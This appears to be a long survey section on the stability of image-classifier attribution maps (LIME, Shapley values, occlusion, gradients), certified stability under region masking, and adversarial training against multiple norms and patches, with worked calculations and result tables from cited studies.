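In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that nearness in pixels is the wrong criterion for choosing which images' explanations to compare. In one of their examples, random noise of up to ±0.05 changed the label on about half of the noisy copies, and up to ±0.06 changed it on 85%. Even when the label stays the same, its score may change a lot, and then the explanation map should change too. They therefore compare only images that lie within a fixed L2 distance and whose raw scores for the predicted label differ by at most δ. To find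 such images, they train a separate image generator for each photograph.

This makes sense for comparing attribution methods on one network, because it stops the network's fragility from counting against the method. It is less suitable for comparing a standard network with a pixel-robust one, because fragility is part of what is being compared. In that case, a tester could report both the share of noisy copies whose score stays within δ and the distance between maps among those copies.

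### A bound for explanations that remove features

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a limit on how far a small pixel change can move an explanation made by hiding features. They assume that the network's score f is Lipschitz, which means that for some constant L, the scores of any two images differ by at most L times the L2 distance between them. If φ(x) is the map for image x and d is the number of features it scores, then

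$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\;\le\;2\sqrt{d}\;L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

The proof starts by hiding the same features in both images with the same filler. The masked images are no further apart than the originals, so their scores differ by at most L‖x − x′‖. An attribution is a difference between scores with and without the feature, or an average of such differences, so it changes by at most twice that amount. Combining d attributions into one L2 distance multiplies this bound by √d.

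The bound applies to occlusion that hides one region at a time and to Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features. The bound is half as large for RISE, which averages the scores of randomly masked images in which the feature is visible. Lin and colleagues treat LIME separately because its behaviour depends on its weighting and other settings.

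If scores lie between 0 and 1, two occlusion maps can be at most 2√d apart, so the bound is informative only if L‖x − x′‖ is below 1. If an attacker can lower a probability from 0.9 to 0.1 with a change of L2 norm 0.5, then L is at least 1.6, and the bound is useless for any change with norm above 0.625. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often far too cautious.

The Lipschitz condition also has to hold everywhere, including on images with large greyed-out regions, which lie far outside the set that adversarial training covers. So the theorem doesn't imply that a pixel-robust network has steadier occlusion maps, although it gives a sufficient condition for them. Lin and colleagues suggest lowering L directly, and tested weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. On wine-quality data and MNIST, networks with more weight decay had Shapley values that changed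 less under input noise.

The constant also depends on the filler. With a fixed filler, the masked scores keep the constant L. If the method instead fills the gap with plausible content inferred from the visible pixels, a small change to those pixels can also change the filler. The constant then grows to L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible score and M measures how fast the plausible content changes with the visible pixels. For some kinds of data, no finite M exists.

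Explanations with the same worst-case bound can still respond differently to the same change. Suppose an image has 50 regions, and a change raises the score of the intact image by 0.5 without affecting the score of any masked image. Every occlusion score then rises by 0.5, which moves the map by 0.5 × √50 ≈ 3.5. The intact image has a weight of 1/50 in each Shapley value, so the Shapley map moves by about 0.07. In both maps, all regions rise by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same and rank correlation would not detect the change.

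### Averaging gradients over superpixels

Gradient maps have the opposite problem, since neighbouring pixels often get unrelated scores. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces each pixel's gradient with the average over its superpixel. This averaging never increases the L2 distance between two maps. Within a superpixel of 100 pixels, it reduces the distance to about a tenth if the maps differ by independent noise, but leaves it unchanged if they differ by the same amount on every pixel.

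However, Gong and colleagues measured how steady the maps were when the network was retrained. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, and two EfficientNet networks for ImageNet from different software packages. Averaging made the maps considerably more similar, as measured by SSIM. As with LIME maps, some of this similarity may come from the shared superpixel outlines.

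They leave robustness to input changes for future research. The same arithmetic applies if both maps use the same superpixels, but a segmentation algorithm run on the altered image may produce different ones. Averaging can also erase real information, for example where the gradient is positive on one side of a stripe and negative on the other.

To check for such losses, Gong and colleagues tested 200 ImageNet photographs. Superpixels raised the Insertion score of plain gradient maps (higher is better) from 54.2% to 62.9%. Square groups gave 58.0% and random groups 42.9%, so it helps if the groups follow the contents of the picture. The correlation between a region's average score and the fall in probability when that region is hidden barely changed, from 27.9% to 27.2%. The best compromise between steadiness and accuracy was 1,000 to 2,000 groups per image. In a 224 × 224 image, each of those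 groups contains 25 to 50 pixels, compared with about 1,000 for the superpixels in the 2020 LIME tests.

### Maps that move by a few pixels

Many studies compare two maps by the share of their top k pixels that appears in both. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, object that this lowers the score for harmless shifts. If the highlight on a petal's edge moves one pixel to the left, the overlap can fall from 1 to 0, although a person would see the same explanation. Rank correlation has the same weakness because it also compares the maps pixel by pixel.

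Their alternative counts a top pixel as matched if the other map has a top pixel within w rows and columns of it. For one flower photograph, an attack on the explanation reduced the exact overlap among the top 1,000 pixels to 0.14. With w = 2, the agreement was 0.40 or 0.62, depending on which map supplies the neighbourhoods. When they also forced the top pixels to spread out, agreement exceeded 0.9.

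The criticism is sound, but a tolerant measure can overstate how well two maps agree. With w = 3, a top pixel in one map matches any top pixel of the other map within the 7 × 7 window around it. If two maps each pick 1,000 pixels at random from a 224 × 224 image, about 63% of the pixels find a match by chance, compared with 2% for exact overlap. Spreading the pixels out raises the chance level. A tester should therefore report the score for two unrelated maps alongside the result.

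Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps before and after a change, and report that 70% of the answers agreed with the tolerant measure and 30% with exact overlap. This is weak support because three of the four possible answers counted for the tolerant measure (the maps look the same, they differ but both relate to the image, or the altered one is better) and only one for exact overlap. Someone answering at random would favour the tolerant measure 75% of the time.

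Their ImageNet results complicate the case for pixel-robust networks. They added random noise to photographs and compared the top pixels of three kinds of explanation map on a standard and a pixel-robust ResNet-50. One kind of map, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph.

| Map | Exact overlap, standard → pixel-robust | Overlap within three pixels, standard → pixel-robust |
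|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.79 → 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.19 | 0.71 → 0.73 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 → 0.56 | 0.76 → 0.97 |

The plain gradient map was less steady on the pixel-robust network by both measures. Bansal and colleagues found the reverse. Their evidence is stronger in one respect, because they tested two architectures instead of one, but they used different noise and measures that cover the whole map. Pixel-robust networks may preserve the overall pattern of a gradient map while the few highest-ranked pixels change. Kamath and colleagues also found steadier maps after adversarial training, on smaller image sets. The claim that adversarial training steadies gradient maps is therefore safer for whole maps than for lists of the most important pixels.

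### Separating the change from chance

LIME maps differ between runs even on an unchanged image, so a tester needs to know how large those differences are. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, propose a test that works with few runs. They add random noise to the image, make a map of each noisy copy, and test whether a region's median score is above a chosen threshold. If the median were at or below the threshold, each run would have at most an even chance of exceeding it, and the probability that ten out of ten runs did so would be at most 1/1,024. The test does not assume that the scores are normally distributed.

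*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) instead measures how much the score distributions of different features overlap across runs. Less overlap means a more reliable ranking. *RoSHAP* (2026) ranks features higher when their scores are strong and steady over repeated analyses of resampled data. It does not yet cover variation between separately trained networks.

### Adding regions to an explanation

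A different approach treats the explanation α as a selection of the most important of the image's n regions, for example the top 25%. The network then receives only those regions, with the rest blanked out. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example in which a vision transformer labels the selected patches of a photograph "goldfish", but the label changes to "axolotl" when one more patch is visible, so the selected patches alone evidently don't determine the prediction.

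An explanation has hard stability at radius r if no addition of up to r regions changes the prediction. In symbols, writing f for the predicted label and x ⊙ α for the image with only the regions in α visible,

$$f(x\odot\alpha')=f(x\odot\alpha)\quad\text{for every }\alpha'\supseteq\alpha\text{ with at most } r \text{ extra regions}$$

Xue and colleagues call this incremental stability. They also define a decremental version, which starts from the complete image and removes up to r regions that the explanation did not select.

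The definition compares masked images with one another, not with the original. If a network labels every heavily masked photograph "crossword puzzle", as a standard ResNet-50 sometimes does, even a random selection of regions can look perfectly stable. A tester should therefore also check that the network gives the selected regions the same label as the whole photograph, which Xue and colleagues call consistency.

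Checking hard stability exactly is possible only for small radii. If an explanation selects 49 of 196 patches, 147 are left to add. The number of ways to add patches, including adding none, is 148 at radius 1, 10,879 at radius 2 and 529,544 at radius 3. Checking all those at radius 3 takes about four and a half minutes at 2,000 images per second. At radius 10 there are about 10¹⁵.

### Multiplicative smoothing

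Xue and colleagues avoid the search by changing the classifier. Their method, multiplicative smoothing, makes many copies of the masked image and, in each copy, keeps each region with probability λ and blanks it otherwise. It then averages the network's class probabilities over the copies.

Adding one region to the input can affect only those copies that keep the region, which are a share λ of them. A probability can change by at most 1 in each, so the average changes by at most λ. After r additions, the leading class has lost at most rλ and the runner-up has gained at most rλ. With $g_A$ and $g_B$ for their averaged probabilities, the label is safe up to the radius

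$$r=\frac{g_A-g_B}{2\lambda}$$

If λ = 1/8 and the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, the radius is r = 0.7/0.25 = 2.8, so the certificate covers two added regions. The difference between the probabilities can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed 1/(2λ), and a certificate for even one region requires λ ≤ 1/2.

This limit makes large radii very expensive, because smoothing hides most of an explanation that is already small:

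| Radius r | Largest λ that can certify it | Average number of the 49 selected patches still visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 1/20 | 2.5 |

At radius 10, the network would have to recognise the object from two or three patches out of 196, with complete confidence.

Keeping or dropping each of n regions independently would give 2ⁿ possible masks, too many to average over exactly. Xue and colleagues use only 64 masks, arranged so that each region is kept in the same fraction λ of them. This is enough for the proof, which does not assume that regions are kept independently. Because the average over these masks is exact, the certificate holds with certainty rather than only with high probability.

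The tests used 2,000 ImageNet images, each divided into 64 patches. The certified radii were larger for removing regions from the full image than for adding them to the explanation, because the network receives more of the image and its top class leads by a wider margin. On a smaller sample of 250 images, an attack often failed to change the label even when it could alter up to half of the patches, so the certificates were probably very conservative. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, and much more for ResNet-50 than for the vision transformer.

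*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) uses similar random subsets for another guarantee, that an explanation will report features an attacker has changed. In its main tests, on text, the method samples 10,000 subsets, each leaving out 80% of the features. It can guarantee that the explanation reports a larger share of the changed features if the explanation lists more features, and a smaller share if the attacker can change more. The method also applies to adversarial patches on images.

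### Why Gaussian certificates don't cover regions

Gaussian smoothing certifies robustness to continuous noise, which differs from region removal because a region is either present or absent. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) apply it to attribution maps. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, make a map each time, and record whether each pixel is among the top K%. If the answer is the same in more than a share τ of the noisy copies, the pixel's status is certified for any change with an L2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(τ). Otherwise the method abstains on that pixel. Across 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet networks, RISE and LRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network, best balanced steadiness and accuracy. RISE makes its maps by hiding regions, so its result shows that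 a removal-based map can be steady under pixel noise.

With σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64. Revealing one 16 × 16 patch that differs from the filler by 0.25 changes the image by 0.25 × √768 ≈ 6.9, almost eleven times that radius.

Adding Gaussian noise to the mask instead of the pixels doesn't solve the problem, because it can reveal regions that are supposed to be hidden. A hidden region has a mask value of 0, so noise of 0.3 would show it to the network at 30% strength. Multiplying the mask by a random 0 or 1 avoids this because a value of 0 stays 0.

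### Estimating the stability rate by sampling

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a rate. The stability rate $\tau_r$ is the share of all additions of up to r regions that leave the prediction unchanged. Hard stability corresponds to a rate of exactly 1. Their algorithm estimates the rate for any classifier, without smoothing:

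1. Show the network only the selected regions and record the label.
2. Draw a number k between 0 and r, with probability proportional to the number of ways to add k regions.
3. Reveal k hidden regions at random and classify the image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 N times, and report the share of labels that match the first.

To estimate the rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of a larger error, it is enough to take

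$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With ε = δ = 0.1, this is ln 20 / 0.02 ≈ 149.8, which rounds up to 150 samples. This number doesn't depend on the network or on how many regions the image has. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 15,000 samples.

Jin and colleagues also offer a test for hard stability, which an explanation passes if every sampled label matches. It needs

$$N\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

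samples, or 22 for the same ε and δ. If more than 10% of the additions changed the label, the chance that 22 random ones would all miss them is below 0.9²² ≈ 0.098.

An explanation can pass this test even if up to 10% of the additions change the label, so passing does not prove robustness in the worst case. At radius 3, that could be almost 53,000 of the 529,544 possible additions, and an attacker needs only one. To rule out even a single harmful addition with the same confidence, the formula requires about 1.2 million random samples, more than twice as many as checking every addition. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may be insufficient where the stakes are high.

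The radius r is the maximum number of patches the algorithm can add, and at large r it usually adds far fewer. Most sets of up to ten patches contain exactly ten, so at r = 10 the algorithm nearly always adds nine or ten. But there are far more ways to choose about half of 147 patches than to choose 100, so at r = 100 a typical sample adds about 74, and raising r further barely changes the result. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that adds exactly k regions, which would make results at large radii easier to interpret.

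### Results on 2,000 ImageNet photographs

Jin and colleagues ran the algorithm on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with 196 patches each, using a vision transformer and two ResNets. They compared LIME, SHAP, two gradient-based methods (Integrated Gradients and MFABA) and a random selection, each with 49 patches. LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by the gradient-based methods and then the random selection.

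This ranking is believable, but it favours methods that resemble the test. LIME and SHAP choose patches by hiding others and recording the score, which is close to what the stability rate measures. The ranking is also consistent with the finding that LIME varies between seeds. Two runs may select different patches of the same dog, and either selection may be enough to keep the label when more patches appear.

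The sampling certificates also gave useful results at radii where multiplicative smoothing can't guarantee anything. They apply to the original classifier but allow some harmful additions. Smoothing rules out all harmful additions, but only for the smoothed classifier.

Smoothing reduced accuracy more at λ = 0.25, which certifies a radius of at most 2, than at λ = 0.5. Accuracy declined more gradually for transformers, probably because their training already involves random masking. Mild smoothing (λ ≥ 0.5) often raised the stability rate with a small loss of accuracy, especially for the ResNets.

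Jin and colleagues explain the gain by writing the score as a sum of contributions from single regions, pairs, triples and so on. A contribution that requires k regions to be visible survives smoothing only if all k are kept, so it is multiplied by λᵏ. At λ = 0.5, single contributions fall to a half, pairs to a quarter and triples to an eighth. Their theorem that smoothing improves the guaranteed stability rate assumes a fixed distance to the decision boundary, but smoothing can shrink that distance. If the lead of one class over another were a sum of single contributions only, smoothing at λ = 0.5 would halve both the lead and every change to it, so no label would become safer. The benefit probably comes from weakening the interactions between regions.

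None of these tests included a pixel-robust network, although Jin and colleagues suggest studying how training for stability relates to adversarial training. Comparing a standard and a pixel-robust network at one radius would take only 600,000 classifications, with 2,000 photographs and 150 samples per photograph. Both networks should start from the same randomly chosen regions, so that differences between their explanations don't affect the result.

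## Training one classifier against several kinds of change

In the face-recognition tests by Wu and colleagues, training on rectangular patches gave no protection against pixel noise, and training on pixel noise gave little protection against eyeglass frames. Someone who needs both kinds of robustness therefore has to train for both. They can train on the worst change from any perturbation set, on the average over the sets, or on one set before fine-tuning on the others.

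### Worst case, average or one set after another

Tramèr and Boneh turned the worst-case and average options into training objectives. For N images and J perturbation sets, the worst-case objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{j}\;\max_{x'\in\mathcal{S}_j(x_i)} L(\theta,x',y_i)$$

and the average objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\;\max_{x'\in\mathcal{S}_j(x_i)} L(\theta,x',y_i)$$

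If an image has a loss of 0.5 under the worst noise and 2.0 under the worst patch, the worst-case objective uses only the patched copy for training. The average objective uses both copies, with a mean loss of 1.25.

The worst-case objective is meant to raise union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every perturbation set. Average accuracy can be high even when a classifier is weak against one set. A classifier with 90% accuracy against noise and 40% against patches averages 65%, but its union accuracy is at most 40%. A classifier that labels the same 60% of images correctly under both has a lower average but a union accuracy of 60%, which makes it much safer against an attacker who can choose between noise and patches.

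Both objectives need a separate attack for each set, so the computation grows with the number of sets. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) compared them with methods that need less computation. They took a ResNet-18 that was already robust to L∞ noise on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it with each method for three epochs (passes through the training images). All accuracies are percentages.

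| Fine-tuning method | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (L∞ training only) | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 151 |
| Average | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 479 |
| Worst case | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 466 |
| Worst step (MSD) | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 306 |
| One random norm per batch | 83.5 | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 | 161 |
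| L1 and L∞ only (E-AT) | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 160 |

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduces MSD, which runs one attack instead of three. At each step, MSD computes one gradient, tries the best move for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. E-AT, Croce and Hein's method, alternates between L1 and L∞ attacks and never trains on L2 attacks.

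Leaving out L2 works because a linear classifier that is robust to the L1 and L∞ balls is also robust to any weighted average of their members. If two changes each lower the score by at most 2, any weighted average of them does too. At the radii in the table, the largest L2 ball inside the union of the two balls has a radius of about 0.22. The largest one inside the set of weighted averages has a radius of 0.61, which is more than the 0.5 used in the test. Deep networks aren't linear, but the table suggests that the argument holds well enough for them.

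The L1 column is the closest of the three to a patch test. A limit of 12 lets an attacker turn four black pixels white, so the L1 ball contains every 2 × 2 patch but not every 3 × 3 patch, since nine pixels can change by a total of up to 27. Before fine-tuning, the network's accuracy under this L1 limit was only 7.7%.

Fine-tuning takes little compute (Croce and Hein needed only one epoch on ImageNet), but a network can lose its earlier robustness if the new training leaves out the old attacks. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network only on slightly warped images, and its accuracy against L2 changes fell from 69.7% to 45.45%. When they then fine-tuned it only on L∞ noise, its accuracy on warped images fell from 54.5% to 11.17%.

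Including the old attacks in each round prevents most of this loss. The table shows results for L2 changes, warping, L∞ noise and recolouring together. The fine-tuning hours include the initial training.

| Training on four kinds of change | Clean | Average | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, from scratch | 84.3% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.09 |
| Average, from scratch | 87.77% | 54.5% | 30.39% | 51.55 |
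| One random attack per batch, from scratch | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.15 |
| Fine-tuning in rounds on the worst case | 83.64% | 57.71% | 36.02% | 26.75 |
| Fine-tuning in rounds with a penalty | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.86 |

Dai and colleagues propose a penalty that discourages the network's raw scores from moving far when an image changes. Compared with worst-case fine-tuning, it keeps clean accuracy about four points higher but lowers union accuracy by about one point. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, however, training from scratch did better than fine-tuning in rounds.

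### How far robustness spreads on its own

Training against several kinds of change would be unnecessary if robustness to one kind spread to the others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested this on 100 ImageNet classes in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They trained each ResNet-50 against one type of attack up to a chosen size, then tested it against 32 attacks. These covered L∞, L2 and L1 changes, changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores, and elastic warping, each at six or seven sizes.

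Training against strong warping generally improved accuracy on strongly warped images but lowered it against all other types of change. L2 training was a better general choice than L∞ training because it gave only slightly lower accuracy against L∞ noise and higher accuracy against everything else.

Kang and colleagues also warn that testing at a single attack size can mislead. A network may resist weak warping because it does little harm to any network, and this can be mistaken for transfer.

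Kang, Sun and colleagues' later benchmark, ImageNet-UA, measures robustness to attacks that the defender has not trained on (*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, 2019). To score a network on one attack, the benchmark adds up the network's accuracy at six attack sizes, divides by the total that adversarial training against that attack can reach, and multiplies by 100. The overall score is the mean over six attacks: L1 changes, warping, JPEG changes, and optimised fog, snow and striped noise.

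| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L2, about 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞, 8/255, and L2, about 9.4 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

As L∞ training got stronger, the score against L∞ noise kept rising but the overall score fell, so a tester who measured only L∞ robustness would have chosen the worse network. Adding L∞ attacks to L2 training doubled the computation and gained 0.1 points. The best jointly trained network gained 0.2 points and had a clean accuracy of 68.4%. Training against a second norm helps if the user needs robustness to that norm, but in this test it barely improved robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

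The benchmark's snow attack covers small regions of the picture, but none of the six attacks is a patch whose content the attacker can set freely. A user therefore can't choose a training method against stickers from these scores.

More recent tests show the same gaps. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench against attacks in several norms. Their accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower on average over the norms than under L∞ attacks, and 23.5 points lower in the worst norm. L1 attacks consistently did the most harm to networks trained against L∞ noise. Dai and colleagues tested an L2-trained CIFAR-10 network against 12 attacks, including those of a later version of ImageNet-UA. Its average accuracy was 44.25%, but it classified only 0.10% of images correctly under all 12 attacks (its union accuracy).

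### When a trade-off is forced

Tramèr and Boneh's impossibility result for L∞ noise and L1 changes has a short proof. In their artificial task, each example has a strong feature that usually equals its label of +1 or −1, and many weak features whose mean is +0.02 or −0.02.

L∞ noise of 0.04 can shift every weak feature of a positive example down, so that the weak features have a mean of −0.02 while the strong feature is still usually +1. An L1 change of 2 can reverse the strong feature of a negative example, so that it is usually +1 while the weak features keep their mean of −0.02. The two altered examples then follow exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same happens with the labels swapped. The error rates for noise and for L1 changes therefore add up to at least 100%, and their average is at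 least 50%.

A trade-off is unavoidable when the allowed changes can make images of different classes identical. With small patches and faint noise, this would require a photograph of a dog and one of a cat to match everywhere outside one small square, apart from the noise. Natural photographs are rarely that similar. If no two classes overlap in this way, some function labels every altered image correctly, though training may not find it.

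Tramèr and Boneh measured a trade-off of this milder, observed kind on CIFAR-10. Networks trained against a single set of changes kept 71.0% accuracy against L∞ noise of 4/255 and 66.2% against L1 changes. Without a trade-off, one network could have kept up to 66.2% under both, but worst-case training reached 61.1%. The jointly trained networks had a training accuracy of 100%, so they could satisfy both requirements on the training images and lost accuracy only on new ones. More training data might reduce such a loss.

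The result on MNIST was worse, for a different reason. The network trained on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks kept only about half of its accuracy once the researchers used gradient-free attacks. Most pixels in these digits are exactly 0, and the network had learned to ignore values below a threshold. This removed the effect of small noise, but it also kept gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks from finding the larger changes to the same pixels that would fool the network. Joint training had rewarded this gradient masking, so anyone who uses it should include Square Attack or another gradient-free attack in the final test.

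### The latest results for several norms

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, combine several sets of weights so that no single set has to handle every norm. They train one network against L1 changes and another against L∞ noise, then train a curve of intermediate networks between the two sets of weights. They choose four networks with different strengths from this curve and copy three layers of each into a single network. A small router at each of these layers picks which of the four versions to use for a given image.

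The table gives results for a small vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes. The L1 limit of 75 is just large enough to allow any change to a 5 × 5 patch, which covers about 0.05% of the image.

| Method | Clean | L1, 75 | L2, 2 | L∞, 4/255 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network from a curve (ERMC) | 67.22% | 42.18% | 50.68% | 40.46% | 37.52% |
| Worst step (MSD) | 69.90% | 62.10% | 49.80% | 38.20% | 35.84% |
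| Robust CurveMoE | 73.58% | 67.62% | 54.34% | 41.96% | 39.65% |

The gain in clean accuracy is convincing, but the lead in union accuracy is less secure. Zhang and Wang also designed an L∞ attack on the router, which the rival methods don't have. The attack pushes the router towards the version meant for L1 changes and then fools that version. It left 38.18% accuracy on the ImageNet classes and 14.58% on CIFAR-100, where the reported union accuracy was 18.23%. If the attack used the same L∞ limit and the figures count the whole network's answers, the true union accuracy can't be higher than these numbers. The lead over ERMC would then shrink to less than one point on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 the method would fall behind ERMC's 15.86%.

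Union accuracies are comparable only when all the limits match. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights, reports the best union accuracy for a CIFAR-10 setup at two sets of limits. One set allows L∞ noise of up to 2/255 and the other up to 8/255, so the two tests differ greatly in difficulty.

### Pixel noise together with patches

Much less is known about training on pixel noise and free patches together. The worst-case objective applies unchanged, since one of its sets can be a patch set. But in practice the patch attack also has to search for a position, which adds computation to every training step.

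Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, came fairly close with a single set of allowed changes that treats regions differently. They reasoned that people notice changes to the main object more than changes behind it, so their attacker could make changes with an L2 norm of up to 2 in the foreground and up to 20 in the background. This set contains the whole L2 ball of radius 2, so true robustness to it would cover ordinary pixel noise as well. They report that networks trained on it resisted the new attack better than pixel-robust networks did, and were about as robust to conventional attacks. But turning a large part of the picture grey can exceed even the background limit, and the attacker can't place a sticker with arbitrary content on the object itself.

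A classifier with perfect union accuracy can still fail if an attacker uses noise and a patch at once. Suppose a linear classifier's score is 2, its label changes when the score drops below 0, and the worst patch and the worst noise each lower the score by 1.5. The classifier withstands either change alone, or both at half strength. Both at full strength can lower the score by up to 3, which is enough to change the label.

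Tramèr and Boneh tested neural networks against attacks that blend two kinds of change within a combined budget. Blending L∞ noise with small rotations and shifts reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) presents a dataset that pairs ten patches with three kinds of natural noise. A camera that photographs a patch in poor light could produce this combination without a second attack. Training on patches and noise separately doesn't include images that have both, so a user who expects such images should add them to training as their own set.

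### Random masking as a cheap measure

Hiding random regions of the training images requires no adversarial attack and adds almost no computation. It works well against plain removal of regions, as Jain and colleagues showed with a retrained ResNet-50.

Random masking does very little against optimised patches. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) compared it with training on optimised patches, using CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Each patch was 8 × 8 pixels, or 6.25% of the image, and had to stay outside the central 10 × 10 pixels. For the masking baseline, they pasted in squares of random values. During training and testing, their attack optimised the patch's content with gradients and could also move the patch two pixels at a time in whichever direction raised the loss.

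| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: attacked | Signs: clean | Signs: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| Random squares | 90.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 20.1% |
| Optimised patches, random position | 90.9% | 36.7% | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Optimised patches, one random direction tried | 91.3% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| Optimised patches, all four directions tried | 91.2% | 54.9% | 97.3% | 89.4% |

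Training on random squares exposes the network to typical fillings of a region, but an attacker searches for the worst one. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same weakness on MNIST when they trained with random pixel noise.

With patches at random positions, the CIFAR-10 network trained on random squares kept 45.3% accuracy after 10 attack steps but only 2.5% after 1,000. The standard network had already fallen to 3.1% after 10 steps, so a short attack would have made masking seem much more protective than it was.

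Training on optimised patches didn't reduce clean accuracy, unlike most training against pixel noise. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images differ enough from clean ones that learning to classify them doesn't interfere with classifying clean images. If so, adding patches to the training of a pixel-robust classifier may reduce clean accuracy less than adding another norm, but these results can't confirm that because the networks had no pixel-noise training.

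Searching for a position may not be worth the extra computation. When Rao and colleagues limited each training attack to 50 passes through the network, using random positions with more steps gave 64.3% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, better than any network in the table. On traffic signs, trying one random direction still worked best.

Masking becomes an effective defence against patches when the classifier hides regions at test time as well as during training. In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images with a randomly placed grey square and a second input marking the hidden pixels. At test time, they slide a grey square two pixels wider than the largest expected patch across the image, so at least nine neighbouring positions cover the patch completely. The defence raises an alarm if the predictions at these nine positions agree on one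 label while those at another group of nine agree on a different one. The protection comes from hiding the patch, and the training makes the nine predictions reliable.

Training on optimised patches also covers plain removal in principle, because a patch that can have any content can be grey. In *IPG* (2025), an object detector trained on adversarial patches also performed well with random noise. However, robustness to a patch that covers 6% of an image is little evidence of robustness to LIME's altered images, where half of the picture is missing.

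### Effects on explanations

Croce and Hein, Dai and colleagues, Zhang and Wang, and Rao and colleagues evaluated their networks by accuracy, so their results don't show whether training on several sets makes occlusion or LIME maps steadier.

The closest evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, who retrained a ResNet-50 on images with missing patches. This training made LIME's explanations of the network more informative, but that doesn't show how similar the explanations were across random seeds. A network that responds sensibly to missing regions may still combine regions in complicated ways, and its LIME maps would then vary from seed to seed.

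### Two users

A company that wants to recognise traffic signs even if somebody puts one sticker on them should train on optimised patches of the largest size it expects, with half of each batch left unaltered, as Rao and colleagues did. Of 1,000 signs with the worst patch their attack could find, a standard network would label 12 correctly, one trained on random squares 201, and one trained on optimised patches 896. Joint training on pixel noise would take extra computation and probably reduce accuracy on unaltered images, so it makes sense only if an attacker can also alter the digital image after the camera has taken it.

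Before relying on the 896, the company should run at least 1,000 attack steps from many starting points and allow patches in the centre of the sign, which Rao and colleagues excluded. If it needs a proof, it can train with masks and use double masking, which certified up to 60.0% of traffic-sign images in the 2026 study of mask-aware training. This figure is lower but holds for every patch of the stated size, including those that no attack has found.

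A hospital that needs stable LIME maps for a scan classifier should first try using more altered images per map, which requires no training. If the scatter σ in the classifier's scores is 0.2, going from 1,000 to 16,000 images reduces the standard error of each coefficient from about 0.013 to 0.003. At 2,000 images per second, the larger sample would take eight seconds per map. Adversarial training against pixel noise is a poor alternative. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, it made LIME's maps only modestly more similar across seeds and greatly reduced accuracy on clean images.

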